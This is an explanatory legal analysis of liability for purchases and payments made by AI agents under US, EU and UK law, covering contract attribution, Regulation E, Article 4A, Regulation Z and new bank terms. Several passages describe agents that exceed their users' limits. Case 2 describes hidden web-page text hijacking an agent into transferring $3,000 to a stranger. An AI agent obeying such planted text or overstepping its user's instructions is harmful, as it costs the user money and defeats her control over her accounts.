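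A recent federal case supports treating the agent as a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on August 4, 2026, an appeals court lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's agent off Amazon's website. The court reasoned that when a customer sends the agent there, the customer is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The case concerned computer-access law, not contracts, and the customers wanted the agent to be there, but a shop will still cite it against users. According to Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, the court weighed, among other things, how specifically the human defined the objective. Ana can therefore answer that her instruction expressly ruled out this purchase.

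### Mistake and the seller who knew

If the order is attributed to the user, the law of mistake is usually the remaining way out of the contract. Stanford's post sets out the test for a mistake by one party from section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The mistake must concern a basic assumption on which that party made the contract and have a material, adverse effect on the exchange, and the party must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, or the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake.

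Users will often have trouble with the first requirement. In this area of law, a mistake is a belief that does not match the facts when the contract is made. Ana had no belief about the $1,450 ticket, because she didn't know it existed. She believed that her agent would follow her instructions, but that is closer to a prediction, and a failed prediction is not normally a mistake.

A further obstacle is that the user may bear the risk of the mistake. A party bears that risk if the contract assigns it to them, if they knew their knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway, or if a court finds it reasonable to assign it to them. A user who has read that agents make errors and lets one buy without approval could be said to have accepted the risk. Stanford's post raises the question of whether that should be the rule, since it would make customers bear the risk of every error simply because errors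 are common.

A seller who knew or had reason to know of the mistake is in a much weaker position. In Stanford's example, an agent books a customer into a hotel in Paris, France, when her conference is in Paris, Texas. Normally the hotel has no reason to know of the mistake, but it does if the agent adds a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

The size of an order can also alert the seller to a mistake. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and an agent that orders 101 two-packs. A small shop that got this order from a household might well suspect an error. In Proskauer's other cases the user's mistake is just as real, but the order would look normal to the seller: a £250 pair of shoes for someone who set a $100 limit, or a hotel in Queens for someone attending a conference in lower Manhattan.

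Often no human at the shop sees the order, which raises the question of whose knowledge counts. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, that program lost its feed of outside prices and stopped placing new orders. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software with a fallback price for a market with too few orders. The software sold ether for bitcoin at that price, about 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

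Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer built into it. He had not set the fallback price to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought of such trades on learning of the circumstances.

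The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, but that reasoning still works for most consumer purchases by AI agents. The relevant knowledge is the seller's, and the seller's checkout is usually still a conventional program even if the buyer's agent is not. TinyFish therefore goes too far in concluding that AI agents have removed the majority's premise. A court could ask whether the people who built the checkout expected orders of this kind to be mistakes, and for a normally priced ticket the answer would be no. The test fails only when the seller also uses an AI model, for example to negotiate prices, because then no programmer chose the response.

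### Rules in other countries

English law has not settled whether a contract made by an AI agent binds its user. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* notes that the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, accepted in 2021 that truly autonomous systems raise questions about contractual intention that older automated systems do not. The question is easier for ordering systems that follow preset parameters, because whoever set the parameters is responsible.

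The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a United Nations text that countries can enact. Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute an automated system's actions, and otherwise attributes them to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that the user did not expect it. This test is clearer than the American one because it concerns the agent's behavior and does not require the user to identify a mistaken belief of her own. It could have helped the buyers in *Quoine*, since few people expect to pay 250 times the market rate. It would not help a user whose unwanted purchase looked normal to the shop.

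The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. These rules also attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer, but they regulate the consumer's relationship with the assistant's supplier as well. The supplier would have to disclose conflicts of interest, which is relevant to Proskauer's example of an agent that favors a partner shop. European consumer protections would continue to apply when an assistant concludes the contract. The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

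Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) binds a party that uses an electronic agent, whether or not that party reviewed the agent's actions or the terms. Its exceptions favor people on the other side of the transaction. Someone who deals with an electronic agent is not bound by the terms if no person representing them could have reviewed those terms beforehand. The Act's rule on material errors by an electronic agent applies only to a person who deals directly with another party's agent, so it does not cover a user whose own agent made the error.

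### Ana's $1,450 flight

In Case 1, suppose Ana lives in a state with the standard version of UETA and her agent used the airline's ordinary checkout. The agent and the checkout formed a contract under section 14 even though Ana did not know about it, and section 9 probably attributes the order to her. Her best argument against attribution is that the drafters' example involves a computer ordering within its parameters, whereas her agent did not stay within its own. The airline will answer that it could not see those parameters.

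Section 10 probably does not help Ana, because her agent made the error before anything reached the airline. The law of mistake is unlikely to help either. Expensive one-off tickets are common, so the airline had no reason to suspect an error, and a market fare is not unconscionable. As between Ana and the airline, the contract most likely binds her.

The result could change if the agent had copied her instruction into a comment field on the booking. The airline would then have had reason to know that the order was wrong, although it would argue that nobody reads that field. Her position would be stronger still if she had used the airline's own booking assistant. The airline would then have received her request directly and responded with a ticket at more than three times her limit, and a reasonable person in its position could not have thought that she agreed to that price.

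Whatever the legal argument, Ana should write to the airline as soon as she discovers the purchase, explain the error, and say that she did not intend the booking to bind her. She should not change the ticket or travel on it, because using it would suggest that she has accepted the contract, which is ratification in agency law. According to Stanford's post, a user who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably adopted the purchase. The airline may agree to a refund while the seat is still easy to resell. Ana may also have a right to cancel under consumer protection law or grounds to dispute the charge with her card issuer.

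## Recovering bank transfers and debit payments

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 is the first law to consult when an AI agent moves money out of a consumer's bank account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation E. Both cover debit card purchases, transfers through a bank's website or app, and person-to-person payments such as Zelle. The bank usually owes nothing for an authorized transfer, so most disputes depend on whether a user who gave an agent her login authorized the transfers it made.

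### The definition and its exception

Under section 1005.2(m) of Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. Actual authority is power the consumer really gave. Unlike a credit card issuer, the bank cannot rely on apparent authority.

The benefit condition rules out many disputes over unwanted purchases, because under the regulation a transfer that benefits the consumer is not unauthorized. A user who keeps groceries that an agent bought against instructions has received a benefit. Lande (2026), a bank lawyer, expects in the note *New Reg E Liability* that consumers will have trouble with this condition. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for retail banks, misreads the condition. It says that receiving a benefit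 takes a consumer outside an exception that favors the bank, when a benefit in fact helps the bank.

Under the exception, a transfer is not unauthorized if the person who initiated it got the access device from the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account, including a username and password. The CFPB's official interpretation applies the exception even when the person given the device, "such as a family member or co-worker", goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If Ana lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she bears the whole $500.

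Once the consumer notifies the bank by phone, in person or in writing, the exception no longer covers later transfers. Some banks also allow themselves time to act on the notice. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version), for example, treats a representative's transactions as authorized until the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act, unless the law provides otherwise.

### Caps, deadlines and the bank's investigation

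For an unauthorized transfer, section 1005.6 sets the consumer's share according to when the bank receives notice:

- If the consumer reports within two business days of learning that the access device was lost or stolen, the share is at most $50.
- If the consumer reports later, the share is at most $500. It consists of up to $50 for transfers before the two days ended, plus any later transfers that the bank proves an earlier report would have stopped.
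- If the consumer has not reported within 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing an unauthorized transfer, there is no cap on transfers made after the 60th day, again to the extent that the bank proves an earlier report would have stopped them.

Under the last rule, a consumer who reports late loses the liability cap only for transfers made after the deadline. Summaries often omit this limit and shorten the rule to "no cap after 60 days", as the Consumer Bankers Association does.

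The two-day period excludes the day the consumer learns of the loss. Under the official interpretation, carelessness does not raise the caps, even if the consumer wrote her PIN on her card. State law or the bank's agreement can lower the consumer's liability but cannot raise it. For debit cards, the card networks' rules usually reduce it to zero, but only for transactions that count as unauthorized.

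Under section 1005.11, the bank must investigate any notice of an error, even a phone call, that it receives within 60 days of sending the statement that first shows the error. It has ten business days to decide, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount to the account within those ten business days, though it may hold back $50. The 45-day limit becomes 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, new accounts and transfers initiated abroad. The bank must report its result within three business days of finishing and correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and, on request, provide the documents it relied on.

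In court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized. A record that someone entered the right password is weak proof, because a thief with the password would leave the same record. A consumer who wins can recover the loss, statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 and legal fees. The court can triple the actual damages if, for example, the bank neither credited the account in time nor investigated in good faith. The consumer has one year from the violation to sue.

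The records a user saves for a claim against the agent's developer can weaken her claim against the bank, because they show that she gave the agent her login. She should not hide this, but her notice to the bank should also explain that a stranger caused the transfer. If she writes only "my AI agent sent the money," the bank is more likely to reject the claim under the exception.

### Whether a hijacked agent's transfer is authorized

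Banks interpret the law to mean that a consumer who hands over a login authorizes every transfer that follows. Goodwin applies this even to transfers beyond what the consumer intended, unless the bank has been notified that access is revoked or has breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association was less confident in January. It said how the exception for shared logins applies to AI agents was "unclear, at best", and asked what happens if an agent exceeds its authority or an attacker compromises it.

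Consumers have three main replies, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The consumer can argue that software is not a "person", so typing a password into an agent does not furnish an access device to a person. Regulation E does define a person as a human being or an organization. But this argument can also hurt the consumer, because a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is just the consumer's tool, the bank will say that she initiated the transfer herself, as if she had used a banking app. The bank can also argue that she furnished the access device to the developer, which is an organization and may have stored the login on its servers.

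The consumer has a better reply when an outsider hijacks the agent. She can say that the attacker initiated the transfer and that she never gave the attacker access to her account. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "initiate", so a court would have to decide whether the attacker or the agent initiated the transfer. The bank's best argument is to compare the agent to the brother who borrows a debit card. If a con artist persuades him to withdraw money and hand it over, he initiated the withdrawal, and the exception covers him. The consumer would answer that the brother made a decision, whereas the hijacked program followed a stranger's instructions. On that view, the attacker is like a hacker who remotely controls a computer while its owner is logged in to her bank.

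*Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981) helps the consumer. A man at a pair of cash machines pretended to be helping the bank with a repair. He watched a customer enter a code, borrowed the customer's card to "test" the other machine, and withdrew $400. The New York City Civil Court held that the customer had not furnished the code and ordered the bank to repay him. The court is a low one and the thief was human, but the case shows that a consumer can let a stranger use a card without furnishing the means of access.

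The user's remaining reply is fraud. Under the official interpretation, a transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. This clearly protects a user who types her password into a fake agent app. It helps less when hidden text on a web page misdirects a real agent, because the attacker may never see the password. Lande asks whether a consumer could also argue that a genuine agent induced her to hand over her card by promising not to buy 260 chicken nuggets. That argument probably goes too far, because an honest developer whose product makes a mistake has not committed fraud, though one that lied about its safeguards might have.

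A claim is safer if it rests on the official interpretation about fraud and robbery than on the CFPB's 2021 questions and answers about electronic transfers. The official interpretations appear alongside the regulation, remain in force and can change only through a formal amendment. Under the 2021 answers, a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into sharing a login has not "furnished" it, and her carelessness is irrelevant. These answers were not among the 67 guidance documents the CFPB withdrew in May 2025. But they are only a compliance aid, so the agency could withdraw them without a formal process, and a court need not follow them.

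The strength of the consumer's case depends on what went wrong. If the agent made an error or ignored a limit, the banks' reading is probably right, because the interpretation about family members and co-workers covers almost the same facts. If a thief used credentials that leaked from the developer's servers, the consumer should win, since she never gave the thief anything. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the outcome is uncertain. The wording of the exception favors the consumer, but she needs a court to treat the attacker as the person who initiated the transfer.

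The developer may also owe these protections. Section 1005.14 applies Regulation E to a company that issues an access device for a consumer's account held at a bank, if the company has no agreement with the bank about that access. A developer whose wallet product gives the user a card or code for drawing on her bank account could be covered. A developer whose agent only uses her existing bank login probably would not be, because the bank issued that login.

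### The banks' terms of October and November 2026

Between October and late November, six large American banks told customers that they bear the risk of outside agents, restricted the agents' access, or did both. The banks' terms differ.

Citi (2026) added the broadest published clause, a new section H in its online user agreement. It cautions customers against giving any third-party AI agent access. If a customer does so, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions. The customer is also responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and actions beyond the agent's authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the login is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi also treats whatever other people or agents do with it as authorized, which would cover a thief who gets the login by hacking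 the agent's developer.

The section does not apply to agents that Citi provides through its website or app. Inteligencia (2026) objects in *AI Agent Liability*, a blog post on the changes, that the same task therefore carries a different risk depending on whose software performs it. The exception is less generous than it looks, because a bank whose own tool sends the wrong amount has probably made an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E already requires it to correct.

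By September, JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* included a notice on AI agents. It makes the user responsible if an agent misreads instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, but it does not mention leaked credentials. An agent must identify itself, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. The same page preserves the bank's obligations to clients under applicable law.

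Wells Fargo's changes took effect on November 24. According to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block such tools. Its summary also holds a customer who lets someone else into the account responsible for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. The May agreement already treated a representative's transactions as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. It defined a representative as a person, but *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, relays an account that the November terms also count AI agents as representatives.

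PNC changed its terms on November 18, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning the same week. According to Inteligencia's summary of a TechCrunch report, the banks will not reverse transactions that an automated assistant initiated, even mistaken ones.

Several banks have also tried to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. JPMorgan said in October that it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes. According to 송, it told customers on October 27 not to share their passwords with AI assistants.

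A bank's ban on sharing logins does not by itself decide who pays for a disputed transfer. A customer who shares her login breaks her agreement with the bank, which can close her online access. But under Regulation E, carelessness does not increase her share of the loss from an unauthorized transfer. To refuse a refund, the bank must still show that the transfer was authorized.

### The Act's ban on waivers

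Under 15 U.S.C. 1693l, no agreement between a consumer and anyone else may waive a right that the Act confers. The section still allows terms that give the consumer more protection, and waivers that settle an actual dispute.

A bank's clause takes no protection away where the Act already puts the loss on the consumer. If Ana's agent misreads her instruction and sends $300 instead of $30, she is probably liable anyway under the exception for furnished access devices. Citi's clause on leaked logins, however, treats a transfer as authorized even when a thief stole the login from the developer. The consumer did not furnish the login to the thief, so the transfer is unauthorized, and a court should refuse to enforce a term that tries to remove the cap on her liability by calling it authorized. Under the CFPB's 2021 answers, which cover nearly this situation, a bank cannot rely on an agreement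 that withdraws the liability limits because the consumer shared account information with a third party.

The clause makes no difference when an agent is hijacked. If the exception covers the transfer, the bank does not need the clause, and if the exception does not cover it, the clause is void. A bank might reply that the clause waives nothing and only records that the customer gave actual authority in advance to whoever uses the login. But then any bank could escape the Act by having its customers agree that every thief is their representative.

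Two other provisions in Citi's agreement conflict with the Act's procedure. Citi disclaims any obligation to investigate whether an agent's actions were authorized or valid, but Regulation E requires an investigation whenever a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer in time. The agreement also makes Citi's records of account activity conclusive unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary. The Act requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized, so a consumer can dispute those records without first finding such evidence.

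The references to applicable law in all three agreements may keep some clauses from being void, because they preserve the consumer's statutory rights. They do little for a customer who reads that everything is her responsibility and never files a claim. A customer whose bank cites its terms to reject a claim should ask for the written explanation and the underlying documents, then check whether the bank has found any authority other than the clause.

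According to 송, no court or regulator appears to have tested the new terms. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, so many decisions would set no precedent and the wait for a test could be long. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers still expect litigation.

### Why the banks changed their terms

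The banks give safety and unclear liability as their reasons. Citi told reporters that it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing banking credentials. According to Albu, Bank of America believes that a human should approve money leaving an account and wants to avoid cases in which consumers cannot trace funds that an agent has moved. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. These concerns are reasonable, because a bank that has to refund a loss caused by an agent it never approved, and often cannot detect, is covering the risk of someone else's product without being paid for it.

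Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent could move idle money to wherever it earns the most. Albu cites a report by Apollo's chief economist in which the average American checking account pays 0.1% while other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. This motive would explain a ban on transfers by agents better than it explains the refusal to refund stolen money.

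Regulators have sent mixed signals. Albu reported in October that they had privately welcomed the restrictions and thought the law on authorization and liability might need clarifying. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that they were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. These reports are compatible because a regulator may approve of blocking agents and still object to refusing refunds. There is no formal guidance. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

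### Wire transfers and business accounts

Regulation E excludes wire transfers and covers only accounts that consumers hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Wires and business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that is much harsher on customers and that every state has adopted in substantially the same form.

Under section 4A-202, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is liable for the payment even if nobody authorized it. Under section 4A-203, the customer can avoid liability only by proving that the payment was not caused by someone entrusted with the customer's payments or by someone who got the necessary information from a source the customer controlled. An agent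 that holds the login is almost certainly such a source, and the customer's lack of fault is not a defense.

Most disputes therefore concern the security procedure. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used stolen credentials to send $588,851 from a construction company's account, of which the bank blocked or recovered $243,406. The bank's system had flagged the payments as high-risk, but the bank did not act on the warning. A federal appeals court held the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer had refused the bank's offer to require a second employee's approval for each wire. Another appeals court held that the customer had to bear the $440,000 loss.

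Banks prepare for this argument in their customer agreements. Citi's customers, for example, acknowledge that its procedures are commercially reasonable, and those who do not use the mobile app accept that they are declining an additional safeguard, much as the customer in *Choice Escrow* declined one. The acknowledgment helps the bank but is not decisive, because commercial reasonableness is a question of law for the court. A business that wants an agent to make payments can ask its bank to require a second approval from one of the business's human employees. If the bank fails to follow that procedure, the business has a much better claim.

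If the bank did not follow a reasonable procedure, it must refund an unauthorized payment with interest. The customer loses the claim if they do not object within one year of receiving notice of the payment.

Consumers who send wires are usually in the same position as businesses, though this is under challenge. In January 2025, in the New York attorney general's case against Citibank, a federal judge held that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act can apply to the step in which a consumer electronically orders a wire. Citibank sought an appeal, and other courts have treated consumer wires as wholly excluded from the Act. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement applies Article 4A to instant payments "as applicable", but still directs customers to report unauthorized ones under the rules for consumer transfers. Under the agreement, nobody can cancel an instant payment once it is sent and the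 recipient need not return it, so the customer has to rely on her rights against the bank.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European refund rules have no exception for payments made with a login that the consumer handed over. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 under the equivalent British regulations. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

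The customer loses this protection if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in keeping her credentials safe. Banks will argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent is gross negligence, but they have to prove it, and the use of the right password is not enough proof by itself. Sharing a login with a well-known product, after reading its safety claims, seems less reckless than sending it to a stranger. A customer who ignored a clear warning from her bank is in a weaker position. The American rule is almost the reverse, because carelessness does not matter but giving out the login may defeat her claim.

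Strong customer authentication may prevent the loss or change who bears it. Banks must check two independent elements from among something the customer knows, something she has and something she is, such as a password and a fingerprint. For an online payment, they must also tie the approval to the amount and the recipient. If an agent tries to send money to a stranger, the customer should see a prompt showing both. If she approves it without reading, the bank will say she consented. If the bank did not require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

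An agent is not very useful if the customer has to authenticate every payment. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments* describes some ways around this. The customer could authenticate once and let the agent use a token for later payments, or she could list chosen merchants that need no further authentication. The law firm says there is no guidance on who bears the loss if the agent then pays the wrong merchant or misreads an instruction. The more the customer approves in advance, the harder it will be for her to argue that she did not consent. She would still have a strong case if the agent transferred money to a payee outside her list.

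A customer can recover her money more easily if the agent's provider is licensed to initiate payments. Her own bank must first refund an unauthorized payment, and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider is responsible. She doesn't get this protection if an unlicensed provider simply logs in with her password.

The United Kingdom also protects people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of such scams up to £85,000 for domestic bank transfers, with the sending and receiving institutions splitting the cost equally. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and gross negligence by the customer can defeat the claim. The scheme may not apply when a fraudster hijacks the customer's agent instead of deceiving the customer, but such a payment is easier to describe as unauthorized. EU negotiators agreed in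 November 2025 on a new regulation that would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's own payment provider. Hidden text on an ordinary web page would not normally count as such impersonation.

### Stablecoin payments

An agent can also pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The Consumer Bankers Association expects agents to use such payment methods because they may cost less than card payments, and thinks Regulation E probably will not apply to many of them. Banks compete with these products, but the association's legal concern is sound.

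Regulation E's protections depend on the user having an account at a financial institution. If she keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet that only she controls, there is no institution to refund her. If a company holds it for her, whether she is protected is less clear. A federal judge in New York held in *Rider v. Uphold* (2023) that cryptocurrency can be "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but another judge there dismissed a similar claim in *Yuille v. Uphold* (2023) because the customer had opened the account as an investment. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to interpret the Act as covering stablecoins and similar payment methods, then withdrew the proposal in May. The GENIUS Act, passed in July 2025, regulates stablecoin issuers and their reserves but does not cap a user's loss from an unauthorized payment. A user who lets an agent choose the payment method may lose her protection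 without knowing it, so it is safer to specify the method in her instructions.

### Ana's $3,000 transfer

In Case 2, hidden text on a web page made the agent send $3,000 from Ana's consumer account to a stranger. Suppose this was an ordinary online transfer made on a Monday, Ana discovered it that evening, and the two-day period also started that day. The last assumption favors the bank, because the attacker never took her login and she may have had no "loss or theft" to report.

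For comparison, the table also shows an attacker who takes $1,000 on the Monday, $1,000 on the Friday and $1,000 on the 70th day after the bank sent the first statement. It assumes that an earlier report would have stopped the later transfers.

| Transfers | When Ana tells the bank | Her share if giving the agent her login authorized them | Her share if they were unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $3,000 | By the end of Wednesday | $3,000 | $50 |
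| | The following Monday | $3,000 | $50 |
| | More than 60 days after the statement | $3,000 | $50 |
| Three of $1,000 | By the end of Wednesday | $1,000 | $50 |
| | The following Monday | $2,000 | $500 |
| | After the third transfer | $3,000 | $1,500 |

With one transfer, a late report doesn't raise Ana's share above $50, because there were no later transfers for an earlier report to stop. But after 60 days, the bank no longer has to follow the investigation timetable or credit her account while it decides, and she may have to sue to get the money. With three transfers, reporting on the following Monday would make her liable for $50 plus $1,000, which the cap reduces to $500. If she reports after the third transfer, she is liable for that $500 and all of the last $1,000.

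Ana would probably bear the full $3,000 if it had been sent by wire or from a business account and the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure. If it had been sent from an EU account, she would bear at most the equivalent of €50 unless the bank proved gross negligence or showed that she had consented. If she had paid for the $1,450 flight in Case 1 with a debit card, she would probably have no claim for an unauthorized transfer whatever the date, because she gave the agent the card, even though the agent exceeded her instructions.

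Ana should call her bank on the Monday evening and confirm the call in writing. She should report that a stranger caused the transfer, that she neither authorized nor benefited from it, and that the agent no longer has permission to use her account. That last statement protects her from later transfers even if the bank is right about the first one. If the bank needs more than ten business days, she should ask it to credit her account in the meantime.

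## Disputing credit card purchases

A credit card gives the user more grounds for getting money back than a debit card does. Under Regulation E, a debit card user can contest a payment she did not authorize, but she generally has no claim against the bank if the shop sent the wrong thing. Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act, which the CFPB implements through Regulation Z. NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), a compliance note for credit unions, points out that Regulation Z also lets the user recover money spent on goods that never arrived. She can withhold the disputed part of her credit card bill during the investigation, whereas a debit purchase takes money from her account at once.

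Under Regulation Z, a user can dispute a credit card charge in three ways: as unauthorized use, as a billing error, or by raising a claim against the merchant with the card issuer. These are independent, so the user can use more than one for the same charge.

### Unauthorized use

Under section 1026.12(b), a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or the value obtained with the card before the cardholder notified the issuer, if that is less. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Implied authority is power that follows from the task, as when permission to book a flight includes permission to pay the booking fee.

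Online, the cardholder often owes nothing. An issuer can charge her the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify her, and a card number with its expiry date and security code does not count. A digital wallet that checks her face or fingerprint might count. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* describes these limits as much more expansive than Regulation E's.

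Authority is the harder condition. As written, the test is worse for the user than Regulation E's, because apparent authority is enough to make her liable for a charge. State law determines whether authority exists, but for a borrowed card the official interpretation applies the same rule as Regulation E, under which the cardholder is liable for charges beyond what she permitted until she notifies the issuer.

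A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company gave a fuel card to the chief pilot of the firm that managed its jet and told him not to use it for charter flights, but he charged about $89,000 of fuel for them. The court held that he had apparent authority because the fuel sellers saw that he had the right card and didn't know about the restriction. An agent that has Ana's card and a spending limit unknown to merchants is in much the same position. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the same court held that a cardholder who fails to examine her statements can create apparent authority for later charges, so a user whose agent shops every week has reason to read every statement.

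A user has a much better claim if the agent was hijacked. The official interpretation of the credit card rule treats a transaction as unauthorized if someone obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". The parallel passage for Regulation E mentions only obtaining the access device. An attacker who hijacks the agent with hidden text and never sees the card number therefore fits the credit card rule better than Regulation E, although the issuer can still argue that the agent initiated the purchase.

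The user can report unauthorized use by phone, in person or in writing, with no fixed deadline. If the issuer wants to hold her liable, it must investigate reasonably, and it cannot reject her claim just because she didn't supply an affidavit or a police report. Unlike Regulation E, this protection covers cards issued for business use. An organization with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

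### Billing errors

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a billing error includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The official examples are different goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery, delivery to the wrong place, and goods that the consumer refused because they did not comply with the contract. Complaints about the quality of goods the consumer accepted do not qualify.

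For agent purchases, the important question is whether the agent's agreement counts as the user's. If an agent orders one pair of shoes and the shop sends two, the charge is a billing error, but if the agent mistakenly orders two, the shop has delivered what was agreed. The words "not accepted" help the user a little more, and Goodwin thinks they make it easier to back out of an agent's purchase than the test for authority does. A user who refuses the second pair at the door can say that she never accepted it. But acceptance depends on state law, and Regulation Z also counts acceptance by the consumer's "designee", which a merchant will say the agent was.

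The timetable is strict on both sides:

- The issuer must receive written notice within 60 days after it sent the first statement showing the charge. The notice must go to the address given for billing errors, or through an electronic channel that the issuer accepts for this purpose.
- The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute.
- It must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and in any case within 90 days.

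While the dispute is pending, the user need not pay the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it, report it as delinquent or close her account for disputing it in good faith. She doesn't have to approach the merchant first. An issuer that misses the deadline generally has to credit her, and it cannot later take back a credit on the basis of new evidence. Once the issuer has followed the procedure, it can disregard any further complaint that is substantially the same, so the user has good reason to include her evidence in the first notice.

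A user who cannot tell what her agent bought can also request clarification of the charge, including documentary evidence. The request counts as a billing error and starts the same timetable, unless she is asking for a receipt only for her own records.

### Claims against the merchant

*Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes a separate duty of the issuer under section 1026.12(c). A cardholder can raise against the issuer any claim or defense that she has against the merchant over the purchase, except a tort claim. Unlike the billing-error rules, this covers defects in goods she accepted. She must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant. The purchase must exceed $50 and must have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The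 amount and location limits do not apply to some merchants with ties to the issuer, such as a company it controls.

The distance limit is hard to apply to online purchases, because state law determines where they took place. The claim also covers only the credit still outstanding on the purchase when the cardholder first complains, so one who has already paid the bill has nothing left to withhold. She can still report a billing error if the 60 days have not passed.

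The United Kingdom gives cardholders more protection. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card issuer liable alongside the merchant for breach of contract or misrepresentation on items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. It has no distance limit, and the customer can claim after paying her bill. In both countries, though, she needs a valid claim against the merchant, and an agent's mistake alone does not give her one.

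The routes match the failures as follows.

| What went wrong | Route under Regulation Z | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction was vague or wrong | None | The user pays, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent made an error | None, if the shop supplied what the agent ordered | The user pays |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Unauthorized use, but apparent authority usually defeats it | The user usually pays |
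| Someone hijacked the agent | Unauthorized use | The user probably owes nothing, or at most $50 |
| The shop supplied something other than the order | Billing error, or a claim against the merchant | The user gets a refund or credit |

### From complaint to final loss

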